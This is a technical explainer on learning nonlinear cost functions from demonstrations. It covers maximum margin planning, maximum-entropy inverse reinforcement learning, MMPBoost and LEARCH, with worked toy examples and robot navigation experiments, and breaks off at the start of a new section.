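# Learning nonlinear cost functions from demonstrations: boosting, feature construction and Gaussian processes

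## Linear cost functions and where they fail (2000–2006)

A cost function assigns a number to each action a robot could take in each state, and a planning algorithm searches for the path with the lowest total. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent instead maximizes the sum of numerical rewards, and cost is negative reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a cost or reward function that could explain an expert's demonstrations, which are the paths or action sequences the expert produced.

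Researchers began learning cost functions from demonstrations because the functions are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane, the curb and pedestrians, and although both of them could drive competently, they did not believe they could write down the weights. Field robotics had the same problem. A robot's perception software outputs slope, vegetation or the density of laser returns, but its planner needs costs. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, observed that engineers usually converted these outputs to costs with hand-made heuristics, which they checked by watching what the robot did.

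One can instead train a network to copy the expert's actions without learning a cost function. ALVINN, a 1989 system, predicted a steering angle from an image of the road this way. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell call this approach myopic because the current features must capture everything about an action's long-term consequences, and a classifier that agrees with the expert almost everywhere can still choose a sequence of actions that never reaches the goal. With a learned cost function, the planner works out the long-term consequences. The function can also be used on a new map if the same features can be measured there.

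The early methods relied on one strong assumption. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features that a person had picked, as *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes in its survey of earlier work.

### Planning with features

The standard model of the setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T and a reward function r. T gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. The model may also have a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later. In the inverse problem, everything is known except r.

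A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. When followed from the start, it passes through each state-action pair some expected number of times, and these numbers form a vector of visitation counts, μ. If c is the vector of costs, with one entry per state-action pair, then the policy's total expected cost is c·μ. Planning means finding the feasible μ that minimizes c·μ, where feasible means that the expected flow into each state equals the flow out, except at the start and the goal. On a map with deterministic moves, μ is a list of ones and zeros marking the steps of a path, and fast search algorithms such as A* find the path with the lowest total cost.

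Each state-action pair also has a vector of primitive features, which are measured properties chosen by the designer. These vectors are stacked into a matrix F. A linear cost is a sum of the features weighted by w, so the total cost of a policy is w·Fμ, where Fμ is the vector of the policy's feature sums. If a path crosses five road cells and two grass cells, its feature sums are 5 and 2, and with a weight of 1 on road and 4 on grass it costs 13. The cost depends only on these sums, not on the order of the cells or which cells were adjacent, and this compression is why linear methods work and also why they fail.

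### Many rewards fit the same behavior

Ng and Russell set out the problem for Markov decision processes in 2000. Their *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterizes the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. This set is inconveniently large and always contains the reward that is zero everywhere. Under that reward all policies collect the same total, so every policy is optimal, including ones much worse than the expert's.

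Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because multiplying all rewards by a positive constant or adding bonuses that cancel out along any path does not change the optimal policy. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that other differences do change it, perhaps only in states that the expert never visited. A learner that picks the wrong one of these rewards can look perfect on the training map and plan badly on the next. More data of the same kind does not solve this problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behavior leaves the reward undetermined.

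Every method therefore needs another principle for choosing a reward. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell kept the requirement that the expert's policy be optimal and then maximized additional desirable properties of the reward. Abbeel and Ng avoided this problem.

### Matching feature sums

Abbeel and Ng gave up on recovering the expert's reward and asked only for a policy that scores as well as the expert under it. Suppose the unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features, with true weights w*. The expert's expected return is w*·Fμ_E, where μ_E stands for the expert's visitation counts (discounted, so that later visits count for less). Any other policy with counts μ earns w*·Fμ. If the two vectors of feature sums lie within a distance ε of each other, and w* has length at most 1, then

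|w*·Fμ − w*·Fμ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖Fμ − Fμ_E‖ ≤ ε.

So the policy does nearly as well as the expert whatever the weights are, and nobody has to know them.

Their algorithm finds such a policy in rounds. It starts from an arbitrary policy and computes its feature sums. In each round it finds the weight vector of length at most 1 under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is below ε, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it solves the planning problem using the reward defined by those weights and adds the resulting policy to the collection. At the end, either a designer picks a policy by inspection, or the program mixes the policies so that the mixture's feature sums come close to the expert's. To run the mixture, the program draws one policy at random before the first step and follows it to the end.

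Two theorems bound the effort. With k features, the number of rounds grows no faster than k/((1−γ)²ε²), times a logarithm. The number m of demonstrations that suffices, for a failure probability of at most δ, is

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ).

This bound is loose. For 64 features, a discount of 0.99, an ε equal to a tenth of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, it comes to about 100,000 trajectories. In Abbeel and Ng's own gridworld, which had the same number of features and the same discount, their method needed only a few demonstrations to approach the expert's performance, far fewer than methods that copied actions. The grid measured 128 by 128 cells, divided into blocks of 16 by 16 with one feature for each block, and 30% of moves did not go as intended. Only a few blocks carried reward. Because the true reward was constructed as a weighted sum of the features, the experiment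 shows how few demonstrations are needed when the linear assumption holds, but does not test what happens when it fails.

Their other experiment used a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that sought them. For each style, a policy chosen by eye from 30 rounds reproduced the driving, though there was no true reward to score it against. Five of the features marked the car's lane or the side of the road it was on. The other ten divided the distance to the nearest car in the current lane into bins, each with its own weight. A single distance feature could only have made closeness steadily better or steadily worse, whereas ten bins can represent any shape. Abbeel and Ng had therefore built the nonlinearity into the features by hand.

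If the reward is a nonlinear function of the features, the return is still a sum of rewards over visited states, but it no longer depends on Fμ alone, so the inequality above no longer applies. Two policies can have identical feature sums and earn very different returns. Abbeel and Ng partly address this by showing that if the true reward is a weighted sum of features plus a residual, their algorithm does worse than the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest residual. This bound guarantees little when the residual is large, and Ratliff and colleagues say that feature matching is no longer a relevant condition once rewards are nonlinear.

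They also argue that, in the linear case, there is almost never an optimal policy whose feature sums match the demonstrated ones, because human experts make mistakes and do not act inside the simplified decision process that the engineer wrote down. Matching the sums then requires a mixture of policies, but infinitely many mixtures match, and they can behave quite differently from one another.

### Maximum margin planning

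Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced maximum margin planning (MMP), which searches for a cost function that gives the demonstration a lower cost than every other path, by a margin that grows with how much the other path differs from the demonstration. MMP does not assume that the expert was minimizing anything. The derivation below follows the version in *Learning to Search*, which uses costs; the 2006 paper uses rewards, so its signs are reversed.

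Each training example i consists of a map with features Fᵢ, a demonstration with visitation counts μᵢ, and a loss vector lᵢ that states how bad it is to pass through each state-action pair when the expert went elsewhere. The simplest choice is 0 on the demonstrated path and 1 off it. Ratliff and his colleagues got somewhat better results from a smoothed version that rises gradually with distance from the path, because human demonstrations wobble and a near miss should count as almost right. The total loss of a path with counts μ is lᵢ·μ. The requirement is then

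w·Fᵢμᵢ ≤ w·Fᵢμ − lᵢ·μ  for every feasible μ.

The demonstration's cost must be lower than each alternative's by at least that alternative's loss. If w is zero, this constraint becomes 0 ≤ −lᵢ·μ, which is false for any path that strays from the demonstration, so the margin rules out the all-zero cost function.

There are exponentially many paths and hence exponentially many constraints. But if the inequality holds for the path that makes the right-hand side smallest, it holds for all of them, and finding that path is an ordinary planning problem with altered costs:

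μᵢ* = the μ that minimizes (w·Fᵢ − lᵢ)·μ.

In loss-augmented planning, the program subtracts the loss from the cost map before each training run of the planner, which artificially lowers the cost of states away from the demonstration. A cost function that still keeps the planner on the demonstrated path has a safety margin once the loss is no longer subtracted.

Two repairs remain. If the demonstration is cheaper than its rivals by any amount, however tiny, then multiplying w by a big enough number stretches the gap to whatever margin one likes, so the margin means something only if w stays small. And real demonstrations may be inconsistent, so that no w satisfies all the constraints. MMP therefore penalizes the length of w and gives each example a slack variable ζᵢ that permits a violation at a price:

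minimize (1/N) Σᵢ ζᵢ + (λ/2)‖w‖²,  subject to  w·Fᵢμᵢ ≤ min over μ of (w·Fᵢμ − lᵢ·μ) + ζᵢ.

At the optimum each slack is exactly as large as the violation it covers. Substituting the violation for the slack removes the constraints and leaves the MMP objective:

R(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ w·Fᵢμᵢ − min over μ of (w·Fᵢμ − lᵢ·μ) ] + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The minimum of a family of linear functions is concave and its negative is convex, so R is convex and any local minimum is global. The bracket is also an upper bound on lᵢ·μ̂, the loss of the plan μ̂ that the robot would choose under w without any handicap, because the cost of μ̂ is no higher than that of the demonstration. Reducing R therefore lowers an upper bound on how far the robot's plans stray from the expert's on the training maps.

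R has kinks where the best loss-augmented path switches from one route to another, and an ordinary gradient does not exist there. A subgradient, the slope of any one of the linear pieces that meet at the kink, does the job:

g = (1/N) Σᵢ Fᵢ(μᵢ − μᵢ*) + λw.

Apart from the λw term, g is the feature sums of the demonstration minus those of the loss-augmented plan. The program repeatedly plans a path, computes g, and moves w by a step of size α against g. If the demonstration follows ten cells of road and the plan cuts across six cells of grass, the step lowers the weight on road and raises the weight on grass. A* needs strictly positive costs, so if a step makes any cost zero or negative, the program moves w back to a nearby value that keeps them all positive.

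In 2006, Ratliff and colleagues also turned the whole problem into a single quadratic program with a manageable number of constraints. Solving it is at least as hard as solving a planning problem by linear programming, so this approach loses the speed of A*, which the subgradient method keeps. The subgradient method converges quickly to a neighborhood of the minimum with a small constant step, and more slowly to the minimum itself with steps that shrink like 1/t.

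They first tested transfer by giving the learner an example path in one region of a map and running the planner on a separate region. With a cost map learned from an example that kept to the road, A* kept to roads in the new region. An example that kept out of sight produced covert routes from the same features. They report these results qualitatively, as pictures, and a good feature set already isolates concepts like roads and cover.

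### The maximum entropy model

MMP treats a noisy expert as a source of constraint violations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, thought this a real weakness when no single reward makes the demonstrated behavior both optimal and clearly better than everything else, which is common with people. They went back to matching feature sums and settled its ambiguity with a principle from statistics: among all distributions over paths with the expert's average feature sums, take the one with the highest entropy, the one that commits itself to nothing further. The answer has a simple form. When moves are deterministic, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward,

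P(path) ∝ exp(Σ r).

Under this model, paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, about 2.7. The expert can make mistakes, but ones that lose a lot of reward are rare. An all-zero reward no longer explains every demonstration, because it now predicts that the expert acts at random. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* later cites this framework as one in which constant rewards do not explain all behavior.

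With random transitions the formula holds only approximately, and it can favor gambles, because a path with a high enough reward gets a high probability even if reaching it takes luck. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, derived the version that handles chance correctly. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, write it compactly:

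Q = r + γTV,  V = log Σ exp Q.

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s: the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. V(s) combines the values of all actions available in s. Replace the log-sum-exp by a plain maximum and these become the Bellman equations of ordinary planning, which is why people call them the soft Bellman equations. The expert picks action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), so the log likelihood of the demonstrations is the sum, over every demonstrated step, of

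Q(s, a) − V(s).

The exponential formula follows when moves are deterministic and there is no discount. Each term is then r plus V of the next state minus V of the current state. When the terms are summed along a path, the intermediate V values cancel and V at the end is zero. This leaves the total reward minus V at the start, and V at the start is the same for every path.

For a linear reward, the gradient of the maximum entropy (MaxEnt) model's log likelihood is the feature sums of the demonstrations minus their expected values under the model. The MMP subgradient is similar, but it compares the demonstration with the single best loss-augmented plan instead of an average over everything the expert might have done.

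Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over twelve weeks, using a road network of more than 300,000 segments and 22 features for road type, speed, lanes and turns. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route driven, compared with 75.3% for MMP and 72.4% for picking the route with the shortest expected travel time. The differences were statistically significant, but small enough to suggest that a weighted sum of sensible features works fairly well on roads. The methods differed more clearly when the demonstrations were imperfect. Ziebart and colleagues also trained controllers on five deliberately noisy attempts to hover a simulated helicopter. The MMP controller performed poorly, while theirs did at least as well as the demonstrations.

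The entropy argument requires a linear reward because it starts from matching feature sums. The likelihood can also be used with a nonlinear reward, since the soft Bellman equations need only a value of r for each state and action, and any function of the features can supply it. Gleave and Toyer remark that a nonlinear reward loses the feature-matching justification but still appears to work well in practice. MMP can similarly use a nonlinear cost, because its planner needs only a cost map, however it is computed. Both objectives can therefore be used with nonlinear functions if there is a way to search that larger class.

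### Two features and a missing product

A very small case shows why the larger class matters. Let a be 1 in cells near object 1 and 0 elsewhere, and let b do the same for object 2. The true reward is 0 wherever a is 0. It is −1 near object 1 alone and +1 near both objects. (This simplifies the objectworld benchmark of Levine and colleagues, which has more colors and explicit distances.)

A weighted sum w_a·a + w_b·b cannot fit all four rewards. The cell near object 2 alone has reward 0, so w_b must be 0. The cell near object 1 alone has reward −1, so w_a must be −1. The sum for the cell near both objects is then −1, but its reward is +1. Adding a constant term doesn't help, because the cell near neither object has reward 0, so the constant must be 0. If the function can also include the product ab, which is 1 only where both features are 1, then −a + 2ab fits all four rewards exactly.

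| Cell | a | b | True reward | −a + 2ab | Closest weighted sum, −a/3 + 2b/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near neither object | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near object 2 only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Near object 1 only | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1/3 |
| Near both objects | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 | 1/3 |

The last column shows the least-squares fit. Its largest error is 2/3, and no other weights make the largest error smaller. The fit also ranks the cells wrongly. An agent that follows it goes to object 2 and avoids object 1, collecting a true reward of 0 while the expert collects 1. No other weights can correct the ranking, because ranking "both" above "object 2 only" requires a positive w_a, while ranking "neither" above "object 1 only" requires a negative one.

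All the methods above fail when demonstrations contain the same conflict, though each fails differently. Suppose there are two starting cells. From the left one, a single step leads either to a cell near both objects or to a cell near object 2 only. From the right one, a single step leads either to a cell near neither object or to a cell near object 1 only. The expert, following the true reward, moves to the cell near both objects from the left start and to the cell near neither from the right start.

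Over the two demonstrations, the expert's feature sums are 1 for a and 1 for b. An agent that makes the opposite choice both times visits "object 2 only" and "object 1 only", and its sums are also 1 and 1. This agent matches the expert's features perfectly, even though it earned a total of −1 and the expert earned +1.

For MMP, let the wrong cell carry a loss of 1, and let w_a and w_b now be weights on cost. The demonstration from the left requires a slack of 1 + w_a whenever that is positive, and the one from the right requires 1 − w_a under the same condition. The two slacks always sum to at least 2, and among the weights that reach this minimum, the penalty on the length of w selects w = 0. This is the all-zero cost that the margin was meant to exclude. The MaxEnt model also fails. Its likelihood is highest when a has zero weight, and it then predicts that the expert chooses each cell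 with probability 1/2 at each start.

The same algorithms succeed on the same demonstrations when given the product ab as a third feature, so the failure came from the missing feature. For any λ up to 1/6, the cost a − 2ab minimizes the MMP objective, and this cost is the true reward with its sign reversed. Under that reward, the MaxEnt model gives each of the expert's choices a probability of 0.73.

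The problem might have gone unnoticed with a less contrived training set. If the two objects stood side by side on the training map, every cell near object 1 would also be near object 2, and the reward a would fit the demonstrations perfectly. On a map where the objects stand apart, the same reward would send the agent to object 1 alone, the one place with a negative reward. A transfer test, which uses an environment other than the training one, therefore reveals more about a learned cost than its fit to the demonstrations does.

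The designer can fix this by adding the product as a feature. Engineers routinely do this when they know from theory which products to expect. The helicopter controller, for example, has a quadratic cost, which is a linear cost over products of pairs of state variables, and matching the averages of those products restores the old guarantee. Elsewhere the designer has to guess. The 22 taxi features have 231 pairwise products and 1,540 threefold ones, and most measurements are not yes-or-no, so the designer must also decide how near counts as "near". In the extreme case, the designer can use a separate feature for every state-action pair, which, as Abbeel and Ng observe, can express any reward. But such a table has no entries for a new map, so it loses the transfer between maps that made a cost function attractive.

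Alternatively, the learner can find the product. Abbeel and Ng had already listed nonlinear rewards and automatic feature construction as open problems in 2004. The first method to address them extended MMP with functional gradients, which adjust a whole function instead of the list of weights that the subgradient above adjusts.

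## Boosting new features into maximum margin planning (2006–2007)

Boosting builds an accurate predictor by adding together many simple ones, known as weak learners. A common weak learner is a small decision tree, which applies a few yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether the slope is above 10 degrees, and outputs one number for each combination of results. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, trains each new weak learner with more weight on the examples that the sum so far gets wrong. In 2006, *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, by Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, used boosting to add features that MMP lacked. Its algorithm, MMPBoost, finds where the planner goes wrong with its current features, trains a classifier on those mistakes and adds the classifier's output as a new feature.

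### Gradient descent on a function

In 1999, Mason, Bartlett and colleagues showed in *Boosting Algorithms as Gradient Descent* that nearly all boosting methods of the time were a form of gradient descent that adjusts the function itself. Friedman's *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001) developed the same view by treating the function's value at every point as a separate parameter.

Suppose that an objective depends on a cost function c only through its values at k points in feature space:

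F[c] = φ₁(c(x₁)) + … + φₖ(c(xₖ)).

The gradient has to give the effect on F of changing c at any point. At xⱼ this is the slope φⱼ′(c(xⱼ)), and everywhere else it is zero. Formally, evaluating c at x is the same as multiplying c by a spike at x and integrating. (The spike is a Dirac delta, δ_x, which has area 1 and is zero away from x.) That operation is linear in c, so its gradient is the spike itself, and the chain rule gives

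∇F[c] = Σⱼ φⱼ′(c(xⱼ)) δ_xⱼ.

In ordinary regression, for instance, each point xⱼ has a target yⱼ, and φⱼ is half the squared error. The negative gradient then has a spike at each point whose height is the current error, yⱼ − c(xⱼ).

A step straight along these spikes would be useless, because it would change c at the training points and nowhere else. A cell on a new map whose slope differed by a tenth of a degree would keep its old cost. The program therefore picks a function from a set H of weak learners, which also have values between and beyond the training points. Adding a small amount ε of a weak learner h changes the objective by about ε⟨∇F, h⟩, where the brackets stand for the integral of the product. The best h is the one that makes this most negative. If rⱼ = −φⱼ′(c(xⱼ)) is the height of spike j in the negative gradient, the integral collapses to a sum, and the problem is to

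maximize Σⱼ rⱼ h(xⱼ) over all h in H.

This is the projection step, and standard learning software can do it. If h outputs only +1 or −1, each term equals |rⱼ| when h(xⱼ) has the same sign as rⱼ, and −|rⱼ| when it does not. The sum is therefore the total of all the |rⱼ| minus twice the total for the points where the signs differ. Maximizing it means training a classifier on the points xⱼ, with the sign of rⱼ as the label and |rⱼ| as the weight.

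If h can output any number, the sum may have no maximum, since doubling h doubles it. Ratliff and colleagues then use weighted least squares:

minimize Σⱼ |rⱼ| (sign(rⱼ) − h(xⱼ))².

Expanding the square shows that this maximizes the same sum minus ½ Σⱼ |rⱼ| h(xⱼ)², which penalizes large outputs. Friedman's version fits a multiple of h to the heights rⱼ themselves, without weights.

The program adds a multiple of the chosen h to c, computes a new gradient and repeats. Mason and colleagues stop when the weak learner no longer gives a direction that lowers the objective. They proved that if the objective is convex, its gradient changes smoothly and every round finds the best weak learner, then with suitable step sizes any function the procedure converges to is a global minimum among sums of weak learners. But minimizing the objective on the training data can lead to overfitting, as it eventually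 did when they ran AdaBoost for 10,000 rounds on two small data sets.

### Spikes on a cost map

Planning has no target costs to subtract from, but the MMP objective supplies spikes anyway. Let c(Fᵢ) be the cost map that results from applying c to the features of every state-action pair on map i. Without its penalty on the weights, the objective becomes

R[c] = (1/N) Σᵢ [ c(Fᵢ)·μᵢ − min over μ of (c(Fᵢ) − lᵢ)·μ ].

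As in the linear case, the program finds the loss-augmented plan μᵢ* and holds it fixed while it takes the gradient. R is then a weighted sum of values of c, and the weights are the heights of the spikes in the gradient. In the negative gradient, the spike for each state-action pair has height (μᵢ* − μᵢ)/N, evaluated at that pair. When moves are deterministic, this is +1/N at pairs only in the plan, −1/N at pairs only in the demonstration, and zero at all other pairs. The nonzero spikes all have the same size, so the weighted classification problem becomes unweighted.

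The convergence proof does not carry over, because R has kinks. *Generalized Boosting Algorithms for Convex Optimization* (Grubb and Bagnell, 2011) gives a two-point example of the problem. The objective is 2|f(x₁)| + |f(x₂)|, and each weak learner can change f at only one of the two points. The slope is steeper at x₁ however small the error there, so boosting keeps changing f at x₁ and never corrects it at x₂.

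### The algorithm

MMPBoost repeats five steps:

1. Fit linear MMP using all the features available so far, and subtract the loss from the resulting cost map.
2. Run the planner on this loss-augmented map for each training example. If the features cannot express what the expert cared about, the plan will differ noticeably from the demonstration.
3. Collect the primitive feature vectors along the plan and label them +1. Collect those along the demonstration and label them −1.
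4. Train a classifier to separate the two groups.
5. Apply the classifier to every cell of every training map, and append its outputs to the feature matrix as a new feature.

The resulting cost is w·x + v₁h₁(x) + … + v_T h_T(x), where x holds the primitive features, h₁ to h_T are the classifiers from T rounds, and linear MMP has chosen all the weights. On a new map, the robot measures the primitive features, runs the classifiers on each cell, adds up the weighted terms and plans.

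In Step 1, MMPBoost refits every weight in every round, whereas ordinary boosting, as in Friedman's procedure, leaves a term's coefficient fixed after adding it. An early feature can therefore lose influence when a better one is added, and a primitive feature that was useless alone can gain influence.

The classifier's training data come only from cells on the two paths. *Learning to Search* presents this as the natural consequence of following the gradient, while *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats it as a limitation because the classifier ignores the rest of the state space.

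### One round with the two objects

The two-object example from the previous section needs only one round of boosting. Its true cost is a − 2ab, where a and b are indicators for cells near objects 1 and 2. In the two demonstrations, the expert chose "both objects" over "object 2 only" and "neither" over "object 1 only". Every route has one step, so adding a constant to all costs doesn't change how the routes rank, and the costs can be negative.

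Linear MMP sets all weights to zero, as before. Subtracting the loss leaves the expert's cells at 0 and lowers the other two to −1, so the loss-augmented plan goes to the wrong cell both times. The training set for the classifier is therefore:

| Cell | a | b | Visited by | Label | True cost | Learned cost after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near neither object | 0 | 0 | Demonstration | −1 | 0 | −1/2 |
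| Near object 2 only | 0 | 1 | Plan | +1 | 0 | +1/2 |
| Near object 1 only | 1 | 0 | Plan | +1 | +1 | +1/2 |
| Near both objects | 1 | 1 | Demonstration | −1 | −1 | −1/2 |

The label is +1 where exactly one feature is 1. No linear classifier can separate these points because the two groups have equal feature sums, which is also why linear MMP failed. A tree with a single split does no better than chance, since splitting on either feature leaves one cell of each label in each branch. Adding more such trees does not help. Their sum is always a function of a plus a function of b, and any such sum has the same total over the demonstrated cells as over the planned ones.

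A tree of depth two asks about a and then about b, so it can give each cell its own output. It reproduces the labels exactly, and written as a formula its output is

h = −1 + 2a + 2b − 4ab.

The last term is the missing product. Tree-growing programs usually choose one split at a time. Here the first split brings no improvement by itself, so a program that requires every split to bring an improvement would stop before finding the product.

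Linear MMP now runs again with a, b and h. Unless the penalty on the weights is very large, it gives h a weight of 1/2 and leaves the others at zero. The learned cost is −1/2 + a + b − 2ab, which has the right coefficient on the product and satisfies both margins exactly. It still differs from the true cost, because the two options in each demonstration had the same value of b and so gave no information about the cost of b alone. On a new map, the learned cost would be the same for a cell near both objects as for a cell near neither, although the true cost is clearly lower for the cell near both.

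A third demonstration can fix this without another tree, because the classifier already supplies the product and the agent needs only a demonstration of the right comparison. Suppose the expert also steps to a cell near both objects when the alternative is a cell near neither. With a small penalty, refitting gives a, b and h weights of −1/3, −2/3 and 2/3. The costs become −5/3 near both objects, −2/3 near neither, 0 near object 2 only and 1/3 near object 1 only. This matches the true order, except that the true costs of "neither" and "object 2 only" are equal.

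### Imagery, driving and footsteps

Ratliff and colleagues first tested MMPBoost on paths that a person had drawn over public overhead images. They deliberately used crude features: a grayscale image, five copies of it blurred to different degrees, and a constant. Linear MMP can only take a weighted sum of these features, so it could only produce another filtered version of the same image. The best cost map it found was high nearly everywhere, and the planner took straight lines to the goal. MMPBoost used regression trees with 10 terminal nodes each, and its paths followed the human ones well on a held-out region that resembled the training region. The first tree it learned mostly detected roads, although nobody had labeled any.

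The paper acknowledges that linear MMP had little chance of doing well with those features. In a harder test, linear MMP also had features that engineers had designed for this imagery, and MMPBoost still did better. Both results concern one kind of terrain, and the evidence consists of images and a curve of held-out loss. The description of the experiment does not give the number of paths the teacher drew.

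The driving experiment used a large off-road robot with laser scanners, color cameras and near-infrared cameras. An experienced operator drove it by remote control for several kilometers. The robot's software divided the surrounding ground into cells and measured quantities such as slope, average color and the density of laser returns at various heights. Ratliff and colleagues cut the logs into 301 examples, each with a local map of 10 m radius and the path the robot then took to the map's edge.

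These demonstrations were less clean than drawn paths. The operator stood behind and to the side of the robot and could see things its sensors missed. The researchers also had no record of the path the operator intended at each moment, so they assumed it was the next 10 m driven. They added the cost of reaching the goal from each point on the map's edge, taken from a planner that used overhead imagery, to approximate the operator's knowledge of the ground beyond the map. To help, the operator tried not to react to unmapped obstacles, such as parked vehicles, until they were about 10 m away.

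MMPBoost started from the existing hand-engineered feature maps and added classification trees with eight terminal nodes. After a few rounds, the learned costs gave a clearly lower average loss than the robot's own cost system, which engineers had tuned over weeks of field testing. In one example, the engineered system planned a route that left a narrow trail and cut through dense woods, while the learned costs kept the robot on the trail, as the operator had done.

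The comparison somewhat favors MMPBoost, which was trained to reduce the loss used to score both systems, while the engineers did not tune their system to that loss. Ratliff and colleagues also averaged the loss over the examples in the data set and mention no held-out set for this experiment. With 301 short examples, MMPBoost fit the operator's choices better than weeks of manual work had, but the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on new terrain.

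In the last experiment, the demonstrations came from a program that plans each footstep of a legged robot. Such footstep planners produce good routes but are often too slow for replanning in a changing environment. Ratliff and colleagues trained a simple, fast navigation planner to reproduce the footstep planner's body trajectories. The navigation planner's estimates then guided the footstep planner's search. On held-out terrain for a two-legged robot, the learned map gave the middle of a platform a low cost and its edges a higher one, which makes sense for a robot that needs room for its feet.

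### Without linear MMP in the loop

In *Imitation Learning for Locomotion and Manipulation* (2007), Ratliff, Bagnell and Srinivasa applied the approach to choosing single footsteps and grasps. The method became much simpler because the program no longer planned a path. It scored every available action, 961 foot positions or 2,496 hand configurations, and took the best one. Each round trained a weak learner, now a small neural network, and added it directly to the score without running linear MMP, using a step size that shrank like 1/√t. In the two-object example, one such step of size 1/2 with the same tree gives the same cost as refitting did. For grasps, they also used an exponentiated form of the update, which keeps scores positive.

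The plain version works for single choices because the program only compares actions, so a negative score does no harm. But A* needs positive costs, and repeatedly adding weak learners to a cost function can push some cells below zero. Linear MMP corrects this by adjusting its weights, which is harder to do for a general function. MMPBoost instead turned each weak learner into a feature and used linear MMP in an inner loop to keep costs positive. Ratliff and colleagues later wrote in *Learning to Search* that this approach was harder to implement and tended to converge more slowly. Each round of boosting included a complete run of linear MMP, which repeatedly called the planner on the training maps.

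## LEARCH: learning the logarithm of the cost by functional gradients (2009)

MMPBoost ran linear MMP inside every round of boosting, mainly to keep costs positive. In 2009, Ratliff and colleagues removed this inner run by adding the weak learners to the logarithm of the cost instead of to the cost itself. Before planning, the program raises e to the power of the sum. The result is always positive, so A* can use any cost function learned this way.

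LEARCH, short for "learning to search", is a family of algorithms that differ mainly in the regressor, the program that fits a function to labeled points in each round. The family also includes the version without the exponential, which the previous section described for choosing single footsteps.

### The algorithm

The inputs are the same as for MMP: maps with features Fᵢ, demonstrations with visitation counts μᵢ, and loss vectors lᵢ. Let s be the log-cost, a function that takes a feature vector and returns a number. It starts at zero everywhere, so every state-action pair costs e⁰ = 1. Each round t then has six steps:

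1. Start an empty data set D.
2. On each training map, compute s_t for every state-action pair, exponentiate it and subtract the loss. This gives the loss-augmented cost map exp(s_t(Fᵢ)) − lᵢ.
3. Run the planner on that map to find the cheapest path, μᵢ*.
4. Add the feature vector of each state-action pair on the plan to D with the label +1, weighted by how often the plan visits the pair. Do the same for each pair on the demonstration, with the label −1 and the demonstration's count as the weight.
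5. Fit a regressor or classifier h_t to D.
6. Set s_{t+1} = s_t + α_t h_t, where α_t is the step size.

After T rounds, the program returns the cost function exp(s_T). Ratliff and colleagues often used step sizes of r/√(t+m) or r/(t+m), where r sets the overall scale and m controls how quickly the steps shrink at the start.

The labels and weights come from the functional gradient of the MMP objective, derived in the previous section. They train the regressor to raise the cost where the plan goes and lower it where the expert went. A pair that lies on both paths enters D twice, with opposite labels. If both copies have weight w, they add w(1 − h)² + w(1 + h)² = 2w + 2wh² to a least-squares error. This sum is smallest at h = 0, so it penalizes any change to the cost at that point. A later version of LEARCH, in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*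 (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010), subtracts the counts before fitting, which removes such pairs from D.

The visit counts have to match how the planner adds up costs. If the planner multiplies a cell's cost by √2 for a diagonal crossing, that crossing counts as √2 visits. Many planners also allow for the robot's width by averaging the costs in a window around each cell, in which case every cell in the window receives a share of the visit. If the planner uses the highest cost in the window instead, only the cell with that cost receives the visit, and the objective is no longer convex.

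### A road and a shortcut

Suppose an expert follows six cells of road around a field, and a shortcut across the field would take four cells of grass. The loss is 1 for each grass cell and the step size is 0.5. The regressor can distinguish road from grass, so it outputs −1 on road and +1 on grass whenever the plan takes the shortcut.

| Steps taken | Cost per road cell | Cost per grass cell | Road path | Grass path | Grass path minus loss | Plan during training |
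|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 | Grass |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.65 | 3.64 | 6.59 | 2.59 | Grass |
| 2 | 0.37 | 2.72 | 2.21 | 10.87 | 6.87 | Road |

After one step, a robot using the learned costs would take the road, which has a total cost of 3.64 compared with 6.59 for the shortcut. But the difference is smaller than the shortcut's total loss of 4, so the loss-augmented plan still crosses the grass and training continues. After two steps, the road has the lower cost even when the loss is subtracted. The plan then coincides with the demonstration, the labels in D cancel in pairs, and the cost function stops changing.

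The plain version adds the same steps directly to the cost, so a road cell's cost would go from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0, which A* cannot use. With the exponential, each step multiplies the cost by a positive factor, so the cost can approach zero without reaching it.

This protects the map that the robot uses, but not the loss-augmented map used in training. In the first row of the table, subtracting the loss leaves each grass cell with a cost of 0, and a larger loss would make it negative. That is harmless when comparing only two routes, but on a full map searched with A*, the programmer has to scale the loss or set a minimum for the augmented costs.

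### Multiplying instead of adding

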